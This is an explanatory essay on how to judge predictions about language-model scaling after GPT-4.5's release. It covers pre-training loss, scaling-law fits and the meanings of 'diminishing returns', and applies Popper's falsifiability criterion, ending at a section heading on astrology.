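# Whether Failed Predictions About Scaling Count as Scientific Evidence: Pre-training and GPT-4.5

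## Pre-training, GPT-4.5 and the dispute over what it proved

GPT-4.5 is a large language model released by the American company OpenAI on 27 February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time and was based on the principle of scaling, which holds that training a bigger model on more text with more computing power should produce a better one. Earlier models in the series had supported this principle with large, visible gains. GPT-4.5 struck many users as a modest improvement at a high price, and critics who had predicted that the gains would run out said they had been right. Defenders of scaling replied that the gains had not run out. Much of the disagreement concerns what a prediction must be like for its success or failure to count as evidence.

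### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

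Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, sets those numbers. The training program takes a passage from a huge body of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and compares each prediction with the actual next token. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable, and these small corrections add up over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers, so OpenAI also calls this stage unsupervised learning.

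It is not obvious that such a procedure should produce more than a good mimic. The argument that it can is that accurate prediction takes more than grammar. A model can better predict the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" if it has stored the fact, and the next line of a computer program if it can track what the program is doing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this process produces. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long denied that prediction produces such intelligence, and his forecasts about scaling grew out of that view. In an essay for Fortune (2025), published eight days before the release of GPT-4.5, he wrote that scaling up measures of word prediction is not "tantamount to the kind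 of deep comprehension true AI would require".

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce five more, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce its own answers and reinforce the ones that score well, based on human preferences or an automatic check of a mathematical result. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

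One base model can serve as the starting point for several products. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to reconstruct how the company's models are related. It treats most of them as modifications of one another and counts GPT-4.5 among the few recent base models. But the version of GPT-4.5 released to the public had also gone through post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and some new techniques that use data from smaller models. Anyone who judged GPT-4.5 by talking to it was therefore judging the combined results of pre-training and post-training.

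Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, applies the rule to GPT-4, which according to unofficial reports used 280 billion parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³), or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A second estimate, based on reports that 25,000 chips ran for three months at a third of their top speed, gives the same figure. OpenAI has confirmed neither set of reports, and their agreement supports the estimate only if they are independent.

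### Pre-training loss, worked by hand

To say that one model predicts better than another, researchers need a number. The usual one is pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. The recipe is to look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

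If each word in the sentence "The dog chased the cat" is one token and the model starts with "The", it has four tokens left to predict. The probabilities below, for a smaller and a larger model, are invented.

| Actual next token | Smaller model: probability | −ln p | Larger model: probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| chased | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
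| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.73** | | **1.38** |

A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, about 5.6 for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger. A perplexity of 5.6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens.

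Neither model predicts "dog" well, because the word "The" does not indicate which noun will follow. No amount of training will change that much, so part of the loss comes from the text itself and will remain however good the model becomes. The average loss also doesn't show where an improvement came from. In the table, the larger model improved on "chased" and "cat". On real text, the same drop in loss could come from better guesses about punctuation or about the next step of a proof, which are not equally useful to a user.

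Loss comparisons need test text that is new to the models, since a low loss on familiar text may only reflect memorisation. OpenAI tests on its own internal code, which it has never published. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the team that built the model joking that a model "is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being the single repository that holds a company's code. The loss figures OpenAI released in November 2026 were also measured on its internal code. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, that the figures cover 13 models, all measured on one fixed sample.

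The other precaution concerns how a model cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that different tokenizers give different scores. Suppose the smaller model split "chased" in the toy sentence into "chas" and "ed" but gave the whole sentence the same probability as before. The sum of the logarithms would stay at 6.91, but the average over five tokens instead of four would fall from 1.73 to 1.38, the larger model's score, even though the smaller model had not improved.

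With those precautions, loss falls along a surprisingly smooth curve as compute grows. Researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to that curve and extend it to models that nobody has trained yet. A company can therefore predict its next model's loss precisely enough for the prediction to be wrong. A member of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted by Lockwood, expressed a further belief about what that loss implies: "Lower test loss means greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways." But there is no formula for how intelligence increases as loss falls. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked of OpenAI's loss chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its scale.

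### Why people expected a leap

The belief that larger models bring leaps in ability came mostly from OpenAI's GPT series. GPT-2, released in 2019, could write a plausible paragraph but then became incoherent. GPT-3, released a year later, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. GPT-4, released in March 2023, beat its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). At its launch, OpenAI showed it turning a hand-drawn sketch of a web page into a working site.

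*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the compute for each of these releases at about 100 times that of the one before. It puts GPT-2 at roughly 10²¹ operations, while tmychow puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at about 2.5 × 10²⁵. Each hundredfold increase coincided with a change that ordinary users could see, but this pattern rests on a handful of models from one company, and each of them also benefited from better methods and data.

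In early 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* reported that some in the industry regarded the model, known internally as Orion, as a bellwether for the method of adding compute and data in pre-training.

The GPT-4.5 team said that each whole number in the series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute, so the half step to GPT-4.5 implied a tenfold increase. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen on the day of the release why the model was not GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI can predict how much a model will improve with an order of magnitude more compute and efficiency, and that this model matched what a "4.5" should be. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI had meant the model, known as Orion, to be GPT-5, and gave it the smaller number after it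 failed to show an across-the-board jump. Both accounts call for some caution, because the employees are anonymous and Chen had a product to launch. Both may also be true, since a model can perform as well as its compute predicts and still disappoint people who hoped for more.

### The release

In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI called the model "our next step in scaling the unsupervised learning paradigm" and discussed this paradigm alongside a newer one, reasoning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also start from a pre-trained model, but further reinforcement learning teaches them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4.5 answered without these steps, which made it a fairly clean demonstration of what more pre-training could do. However, the public would also compare it with cheaper models that had the advantage of reasoning before they answered.

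OpenAI's statements that day were mixed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks" and spoke of a different kind of intelligence. The system card called it "not a frontier model", a line that Kahn noticed OpenAI had deleted within hours. Yet the company's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), ended with a general law: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." Chen told Kantrowitz that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" and that the returns were the same as before. Neither statement came with a measure of novelty or returns that an outsider could have checked, so scaling's supporters made loose claims about it as well as its critics.

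### The two sides

Marcus had restated his forecast two weeks earlier. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) wrote that he had been saying for nearly three years that the gains from adding data and parameters would eventually run out, and that scaling laws were empirical generalisations, not physical laws. When GPT-4.5 was released, he declared the matter settled in *Hot take*, writing "I was right". He wrote that scaling "was a hypothesis" and that the industry had spent about twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo Project on it, with little to show for the money. He called the new model "mostly a nothing burger" and said it still hallucinated facts and made stupid errors.

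Some of his critics said that his forecasts were too loose to test, because phrases such as "diminishing returns" or "no massive advance" fit almost any outcome if the forecaster gets to interpret them afterwards. Others said that the scaling laws had held. tmychow used a family of Meta models that differed mainly in size to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend for a model with ten times the compute of GPT-4. After OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Raschka read them as confirmation that pre-training had never plateaued.

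These answers are hard to reconcile. If Marcus's forecast was too vague to come true, it was also too vague for the data to refute, so critics cannot make both objections. Marcus has a similar problem. He called scaling a hypothesis and held that the evidence had gone against it. That assumes the hypothesis ruled out some result, but a benchmark trend that continues as before is hard to count as that result. Marcus may also have been discussing errors and usefulness while his critics were discussing curves.

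Can an informal forecast like his be tested, and by what rules? If it came true, would that support the theory he drew it from, that a system that predicts words will never be a mind that understands them, or would a quite different theory have led to the same forecast? And what would people who say that scaling works have to commit to in advance so that some result could prove them wrong?

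## What "scaling works" and "diminishing returns" can mean

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Mark Chen said the returns to scaling were the same as before, and Gary Marcus said scaling had failed. Both could have been right, because people use "scaling works" to make at least three different claims.

The loss claim is that pre-training loss will keep falling along the fitted scaling law as compute grows. The capability claim is that lower loss will keep producing abilities that matter to users. The sufficiency claim is that scaling leads to human-level AI without new methods. Philosophers make a related distinction between a weak and a strong scaling hypothesis. Each claim needs its own evidence, since an earlier one can hold while a later one fails.

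### Loss, ability and human-level AI

The loss claim can be true without the capability claim. Since loss averages over all tokens, a larger model might achieve lower loss entirely through better guesses about punctuation, which its users would not notice. A model can also be capable despite high loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable at almost everything.

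In practice, loss and benchmark scores are related. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), measured their base models' loss on text newer than any of their training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then compared the results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. But among models with the same loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. So about half the progress came from something other than lower loss, probably mostly post-training. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 19 models, and the 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

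Loss and ability can also change at different speeds. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The Epoch index shows no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR have suggested that models differ in how well they use a long sequence of output tokens, which loss on single tokens would not measure. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

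Even if the capability claim is true and every drop in loss brings something useful, human-level AI may still need a method other than pre-training. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Loss does not measure that kind of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

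None of this counts against the capability claim. Loss hardly fell in those years, so nobody should have expected lower loss to bring much new ability. The evidence is harder to reconcile with the sufficiency claim, unless reinforcement learning also counts as scaling. Anyone who defends the sufficiency claim has to define "new method" beforehand. Otherwise they can count any technique that succeeds as scaling afterwards, and no result could refute the claim.

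### The power law

The loss claim is the only one of the three that comes with a formula. A common form is

L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^a

Here C is the compute used for training and L(C) is the resulting loss. E is the irreducible loss, the minimum set by the text itself. The second term is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The constant C₀ is the amount of compute at which the reducible loss equals 1. The exponent a determines how fast the reducible loss falls as compute increases.

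If a = 0.05, close to the compute exponent that OpenAI researchers found in 2020, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, removing about 11% of it. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The table starts from an invented model with a floor of 1 and a reducible loss of 1.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
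|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | 2.000 | |
| 10× | 0.891 | 1.891 | 0.109 |
| 100× | 0.794 | 1.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000× | 0.708 | 1.708 | 0.086 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.501 | 1.501 | 0.207, over three tenfold steps |

Each tenfold step removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible loss, so the amount removed shrinks each time. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −a, but the total loss flattens as it approaches the floor. This flattening is therefore no sign that the law has broken down.

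Many published fits leave out the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without it for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Including the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and later fits

The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that loss fell as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and the width and depth of the network made little difference. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the result's influence to that range rather than to the size of the exponents, because a developer could train small, cheap models and forecast the loss of a very expensive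 one.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on spending a budget. Developers should train very large models on a relatively modest amount of data and stop well before the loss levels off. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that this was poor advice. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat Gopher, which had 280 billion and had used the same compute on a quarter of the data. Many researchers now use a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla fit has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

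L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Predict before you train* (2026) quotes its exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If compute is proportional to N × D and a developer splits it between N and D to minimize loss, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), about 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the reducible loss instead of 11%, and halving that loss takes roughly a hundred times the compute instead of a million times.

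Part of this gap comes from how the percentages are calculated. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, so their 11% is a share of the whole loss, while the 30% is a share of only the part above the floor. Both percentages can describe nearly the same next step. The two invented curves in the table below both start from a loss of 2.

| Compute | No floor, a = 0.05 | Floor of 1.3, a = 0.15 |
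|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10× | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 100× | 1.59 | 1.65 |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.00 | 1.39 |

The curves are hard to tell apart after one tenfold step, which is about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but not after three. By then, a model exactly on the second curve would look like a failure to anyone who had extrapolated the first.

So Chinchilla changed the recommended way to train models but did not refute the claim about loss. Kaplan's curve showed how loss fell for models trained in a certain way, and a better way of training reached lower loss with the same compute. The same thing keeps happening on a smaller scale. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, changed the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. In models of 45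 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the standard optimizer needed up to 40% more compute than theirs to reach the same loss, and the advantage held or grew with size. They also needed a more complicated formula to describe the loss, with two power-law terms above a shared floor.

Fits from 2026 give little reason to regard the scaling exponents as constants of nature. *Predict before you train* applies the Chinchilla formula to models of particle collisions, using 136 combinations of model size and compute. The formula's form still held, but the data exponent was much smaller than for language, and the fit could not determine the loss floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, calls the law a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, because different regimes can have different slopes. Marcus's statement that scaling laws are not physical laws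 is in line with this research, but he still needed a reason to expect a failure at one point on the curve rather than another.

The formula also doesn't include a date. OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, and Raschka, who took it as proof that pre-training had not plateaued, said he would still love to see the same plot against training compute. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) makes a similar complaint about METR's analysis, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then, in the spring of 2026, put two years of research into use at once. If that is right, the flat stretch reflects a period when OpenAI had stopped moving along the curve, and the steep stretch reflects it catching up. A chart by date can support the claim that loss is falling again, but it can't show whether loss is at the level the formula predicts for a given amount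 of compute.

### Returns that always diminish

In economics, "diminishing returns" means that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. In that sense, every power law of this kind has diminishing returns from the first unit. In the example with a = 0.05, successive tenfold increases in compute lowered the loss by 0.109, 0.097 and 0.086. The decline per operation is far steeper. The slope of the curve is −a(C₀/C)^a/C, so after a tenfold increase in compute, one extra operation lowers the loss by about an eleventh as much as before.

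*Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the 2020 work "also formalized diminishing returns". Someone who forecasts only diminishing returns in this sense is therefore restating the theory they mean to criticise, and if the forecast comes true, it is not evidence against the views of those who support scaling.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns have always diminished, so "diminishing returns" describes a failure only if results are worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. In the first table, the curve gives a total loss of 1.794 for a hundredfold increase in compute. If a developer trains that model and measures 1.79, the loss claim has passed, even though the improvement is smaller than the previous one. If the developer measures 1.85, the model is still better than its predecessor, but its loss is higher than the curve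 predicted.

This meaning is the most useful for a test because it separates a forecast of trouble from a description of normal progress. But people have to agree on the curve, since a sufficiently flexible one can fit almost any result. The two curves above differ by 0.06 after a hundredfold increase, which is as large as the shortfall in this example. A forecaster also has to say how far above the curve a result must lie to count as a shortfall, since no model lands exactly on it.

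### Whether a small exponent is itself the wall

Some critics think it matters little whether models stay on the curve if the curve is nearly flat. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, accept that the exponents are still positive. They formally define a wall as a change in the exponent's sign, after which more resources make the results worse, and they see no such change yet. But they consider the debate about whether scaling will hit a wall comparatively marginal, because they think exponents this small are already unsustainable.

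Coveney and Succi compare language models with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. Monte Carlo error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/0.5) = 100 times the computation, which the field already considers demanding. For language models, they take the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues (0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute) and generously round them up to 0.1. A tenfold cut in error then takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. At 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times. They give GPT-4.5 as an example of a much more expensive model that writes better and shows more apparent empathy but has no substantial gain in mathematics or science.

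The arithmetic is correct, but the step from loss to error is weak, as Coveney and Succi partly concede. They call loss a "pseudo-metric", note that slightly wrong predictions of the next word are often harmless, and say that a falling loss is not necessarily a sign of success. By the same reasoning, a slowly falling loss is not proof of failure. Much of the loss also isn't error in the ordinary sense. If the total loss is 2 and its floor is 1, no amount of compute could cut it tenfold. Such a cut is also unnecessary, because a model can answer a question correctly without guessing which noun an author will choose.

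OpenAI's own figures show that important new abilities can appear without a tenfold cut in loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The total reduction from GPT-3.5 is 23%. Even with the exponent of 0.05 and no floor, that would take (0.99/0.76)²⁰, or about 200, times the compute, far less than the 10²⁰ times needed for a tenfold cut. The calculation is only illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the exponent for its code, and better methods and post-training contributed to those results.

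The enormous compute estimates also depend heavily on the exponent. With the Chinchilla fit's value of about 0.15, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes a few million times the compute. That is still out of reach, but 10²⁰ is more than ten trillion times larger. Because the main result differs this much between two standard fits, the argument can't establish precisely what is tractable.

Coveney and Succi acknowledge that Monte Carlo simulations usually estimate averages, whereas a language model has to learn how the next token depends on everything before it. They calculate that an ordinary grid method, which divides the space of possible inputs into cells, would scale worse than a language model in more than 20 dimensions, so an exponent of 0.1 looks rather good compared with methods that attempt a similar task.

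Coveney and Succi explain the small exponents as a symptom of a deeper problem. In their account, networks learn by turning well-behaved random inputs into outputs with "fat tails", in which extreme values are common, and errors accumulate in those tails. Spurious correlations, which multiply as a data set grows, make the problem worse. But the small exponents may have a less alarming explanation. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, notes that exponents of around 0.1 appear across many architectures, tasks and data sets, which suggests that they reflect a general property of learning from natural data.

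*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this property might be the number of independent ways, d, in which the data can vary. A network in effect divides this d-dimensional space into small regions and makes a separate approximation in each. Halving the width of the regions requires 2^d times as many regions, and so 2^d times the data or parameters. The exponent is therefore proportional to 1/d. For a reasonably accurate network it is about 4/d, so an exponent of 0.1 would correspond to about 40 dimensions. In the paper's experiments, the relation held well for artificial problems of known dimension and less clearly for image networks on standard data sets. The theory is therefore only plausible, but it predicts small exponents without any build-up of errors.

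A narrower argument about reliability still holds. If a task tolerates almost no mistakes and nothing checks the model's output, waiting for pre-training alone to remove the mistakes may well be hopeless. Coveney and Succi mention an alternative in which a language model proposes steps and other components evaluate them. Such a system can be reliable even if the model often errs. But it requires more than scaling, so the argument is relevant to the sufficiency claim and has little bearing on the loss claim.

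### Gains too small for their price

If loss is not equated with error, "unsustainable" is mostly about money. This gives "diminishing returns" a third meaning, that the gains are too small for what they cost, which is probably what most customers and investors have in mind.

Suppose the first model in the table with a = 0.05 cost $100 million to train and that cost is proportional to compute. The next model costs $900 million more and lowers the loss by 0.109, which is about $83 million per 0.01 reduction. The one after that costs another $9 billion and lowers the loss by 0.097, or about $930 million per 0.01 reduction. Both models lie on the curve. Whether either was worth building depends on what people would pay for the abilities it added, which the scaling law does not predict.

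Marcus's comparison of AI spending with the Apollo Project was a complaint of this sort. So is Coveney and Succi's observation that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to access as GPT-4o. These are fair objections to a product or an investment, but they don't show that loss stopped falling at the predicted rate.

A judgement about whether scaling is worth the money can also reverse while the curve stays the same, because it depends on chip prices, training efficiency and what else the money could buy. When post-training offers larger gains per dollar, a sensible company may delay its next big pre-training run even if it fully believes the loss claim. A better optimizer or a cheaper chip may then make the run worthwhile again. Forecasters who say scaling is not worth the money therefore need to specify a price, a buyer and an alternative, and so do supporters who say it is.

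The claims rule out quite different observations:

| Claim | What it rules out | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss claim | A competently trained larger model with a loss clearly above the fitted curve | Smaller gains at each step; flat stretches in a chart by date; no gain in usefulness |
| Capability claim | Clearly lower loss, with equally good post-training, but no gain in any ability that users value | New abilities at an unchanged loss; gains that cost too much |
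| Sufficiency claim | If it names a limit on compute, a model at that limit that falls short of human level; if it names none, nothing | Any single disappointing model |
| Diminishing returns: each unit of compute adds less | Equal or growing gains from equal additions of compute | Loss exactly on the curve |
| Diminishing returns: worse than the curve | Larger models that stay on or below the fitted curve | Continued but slower improvement |
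| Diminishing returns: not worth the price | Gains worth more than they cost to a named buyer | The loss claim and the capability claim both being true |

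## Falsifiable, falsified, confirmed and scientific

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and it has come to sound like praise because he used it to separate science from everything else, but it means only that the claim could turn out to be wrong. A claim is falsified when somebody observes something it ruled out, and confirmed, to some degree, when relevant observations agree with it. People still dispute what makes a claim scientific. Popper thought that being falsifiable was enough, while in everyday use "scientific" has more to do with how people investigate a claim and whether they give it up when the evidence contradicts it.

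Claims often have some of these four properties but not others. Popper discusses the equivalence principle and Bohr's atom in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983). The table's other examples come from Laudan's *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), a well-known attack on Popper's criterion. The last column follows ordinary usage.

| Claim | Falsifiable | Falsified | Confirmed | Called scientific |
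|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's principle that inertial and gravitational mass are equivalent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Atoms exist | Not by Popper's definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The Earth is flat | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No observation can contradict the claim that atoms exist, because however many places a physicist searches without finding one, there could be one somewhere else. The claim is still about as well confirmed as anything in science.

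### What a failed prediction proves

Popper's criterion is purely logical. A statement belongs to empirical science if and only if it has at least one potential falsifier, a description of a possible, observable event that contradicts the statement. For "All swans are white", Popper offers the statement that a black swan stood in front of a certain statue in Vienna between 10 and 11 o'clock on 16 May 1934. He adds that no such swan stood there, but the criterion only requires that one could have.

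He based the criterion on contradiction because failed and successful predictions have different logical consequences. The encyclopedia article *Falsifiability* gives the standard version of the argument. If a hypothesis H entails an observation O, and O turns out to be false, then H is false too, because a true statement cannot entail a falsehood. If O turns out to be true, H has passed one test but may fail the next. H doesn't follow from O, since something else may also entail O. For example, rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have passed.

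Successes are also easy to find when a theory can explain any case, so they don't test it. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. The theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it (he needed to prove he dared to commit a crime) and equally well a man who dies trying to save the child (he needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue).

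Popper contrasted this with Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, making stars near the Sun appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift in their photographs of the 1919 eclipse, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper adds in a footnote that classical physics could already yield about half of the effect if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. Predicting that starlight would bend somewhat was therefore much less risky than predicting how much it would bend. Predicting "diminishing returns" from scaling is similarly low-risk, because the scaling laws themselves entail them.

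A failed prediction rarely counts against one theory alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem showed that predictions also rest on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments worked or, for a language model, that the training run had no serious bugs. Popper accepted this and insisted that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, but he thought people made too much of it. When Ernest Rutherford's students fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf, about one in 20,000 bounced back. This was logically compatible with the existing model, which spread positive charge throughout the atom, but so improbable under that model that Rutherford and Bohr abandoned it.

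### "Eventually", "never" and "up to"

Whether a claim about scaling has a potential falsifier depends largely on a few words, such as "eventually." "Scaling will eventually hit a wall" sets no date and no limit on compute, so however many models succeed, the wall may still lie beyond the latest one. Popper gives an example of the same form, the claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. If the devil doesn't appear, the claim could still be true, because someone may have left out a detail of the ceremony.

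The claim about the wall is in one respect harder to test than the claim about the devil, because a single appearance of the devil would at least establish that the ceremony exists. If a wall means a point beyond which no larger model does better, one disappointing model can't establish it, since a still larger one might do better. No finite series of models could then prove or refute the claim. It is also likely to be true for the uninteresting reason that the supply of chips and electricity is finite. Optimists make a similar claim, "Scaling will eventually produce human-level AI", which no number of disappointing releases could refute.

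"Scaling will never remove hallucinations" is much bolder, because a single model could refute it. But it needs a threshold, because a test has a finite number of questions, and a model that has answered a million correctly may still invent something in reply to the next. If the forecaster instead predicts that no model will make fewer than one false statement in 10,000 answers on a named test, a single model that does so would refute the prediction.

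That leaves the question of what counts as scaling. Popper imagines somebody who is shown a black swan and answers that it can't be a swan, because swans are essentially white. A sceptic who is shown a model that meets the threshold could similarly answer that reinforcement learning or a search tool removed the errors, not scaling. This may well be correct in a particular case, but if the sceptic can give that answer about any model, the sceptic's claim has no potential falsifiers left. Popper therefore requires people who call a theory empirical to describe in advance some conditions under which they would regard it as falsified.

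OpenAI's statement that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities is a universal claim, like the sceptic's "never". If there were an agreed measure of novelty, a single tenfold increase in compute that brought nothing novel would refute it.

"Loss will follow this curve up to this compute" is the easiest of these claims to refute, because the curve gives a number for each amount of compute. If the curve gives 1.794, as in the earlier example, and the forecaster allows an error of 0.02 either way, a measured loss of 1.85 refutes the claim. If the claim stops at a hundred times the compute, a shortfall at a thousand times doesn't refute it, and success within the limit doesn't show that the curve continues beyond it. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that scaling will go on working, which is a different claim with no limit.

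### From a correct forecast to a scientific theory

A sceptic might argue from GPT-4.5 as follows:

1. According to a certain theory, a system trained to predict words cannot come to understand them.
2. The theory predicts that making such systems larger will lead to disappointment.
3. GPT-4.5 was a disappointment.
4. So the theory's prediction came true.
5. So the theory is scientific.

Even if we grant the first three lines, including the disputed one about GPT-4.5, the step from line 4 to line 5 fails. On Popper's criterion, a theory is scientific because of what it rules out, and a model's release doesn't change what the theory rules out. If this theory ruled out a leap in ability, it was already falsifiable before GPT-4.5's release on 27 February 2025. If GPT-4.5 had then shown such a leap, the theory would still have been falsifiable and scientific, but false, like Bohr's model of the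 atom. If the theory ruled out nothing, a disappointing model could not make it falsifiable.

Changing line 5 to "So the theory is true" repeats the mistake about the wet street. Changing it to "So the theory is better supported" may be right, but that depends on how probable the disappointment would have been if the theory were false, and logic alone can't determine that probability.

Line 2 is also ambiguous, because "predicts" can mean that the theory entails a disappointment or only that people who believe the theory expect one. A system might understand nothing and still get better at every task its users care about. In that case, a successful GPT-4.5 would have refuted the forecast without refuting the theory about understanding. But then the forecast can't make the theory falsifiable. A sceptic who counts the forecast's success as evidence for the theory has to accept that its failure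 would have been evidence against the theory.

The sceptic can make a better argument against the rival view. If the scaling hypothesis entailed a leap, and no leap came, then the hypothesis is false. That inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise. But refuting one theory does not establish another, because both may be false. Optimists can also make the original mistake, by arguing that belief in scaling is scientific because the scaling law predicted a loss that was then measured. That conclusion doesn't follow either.

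### Astrology makes falsifiable claims

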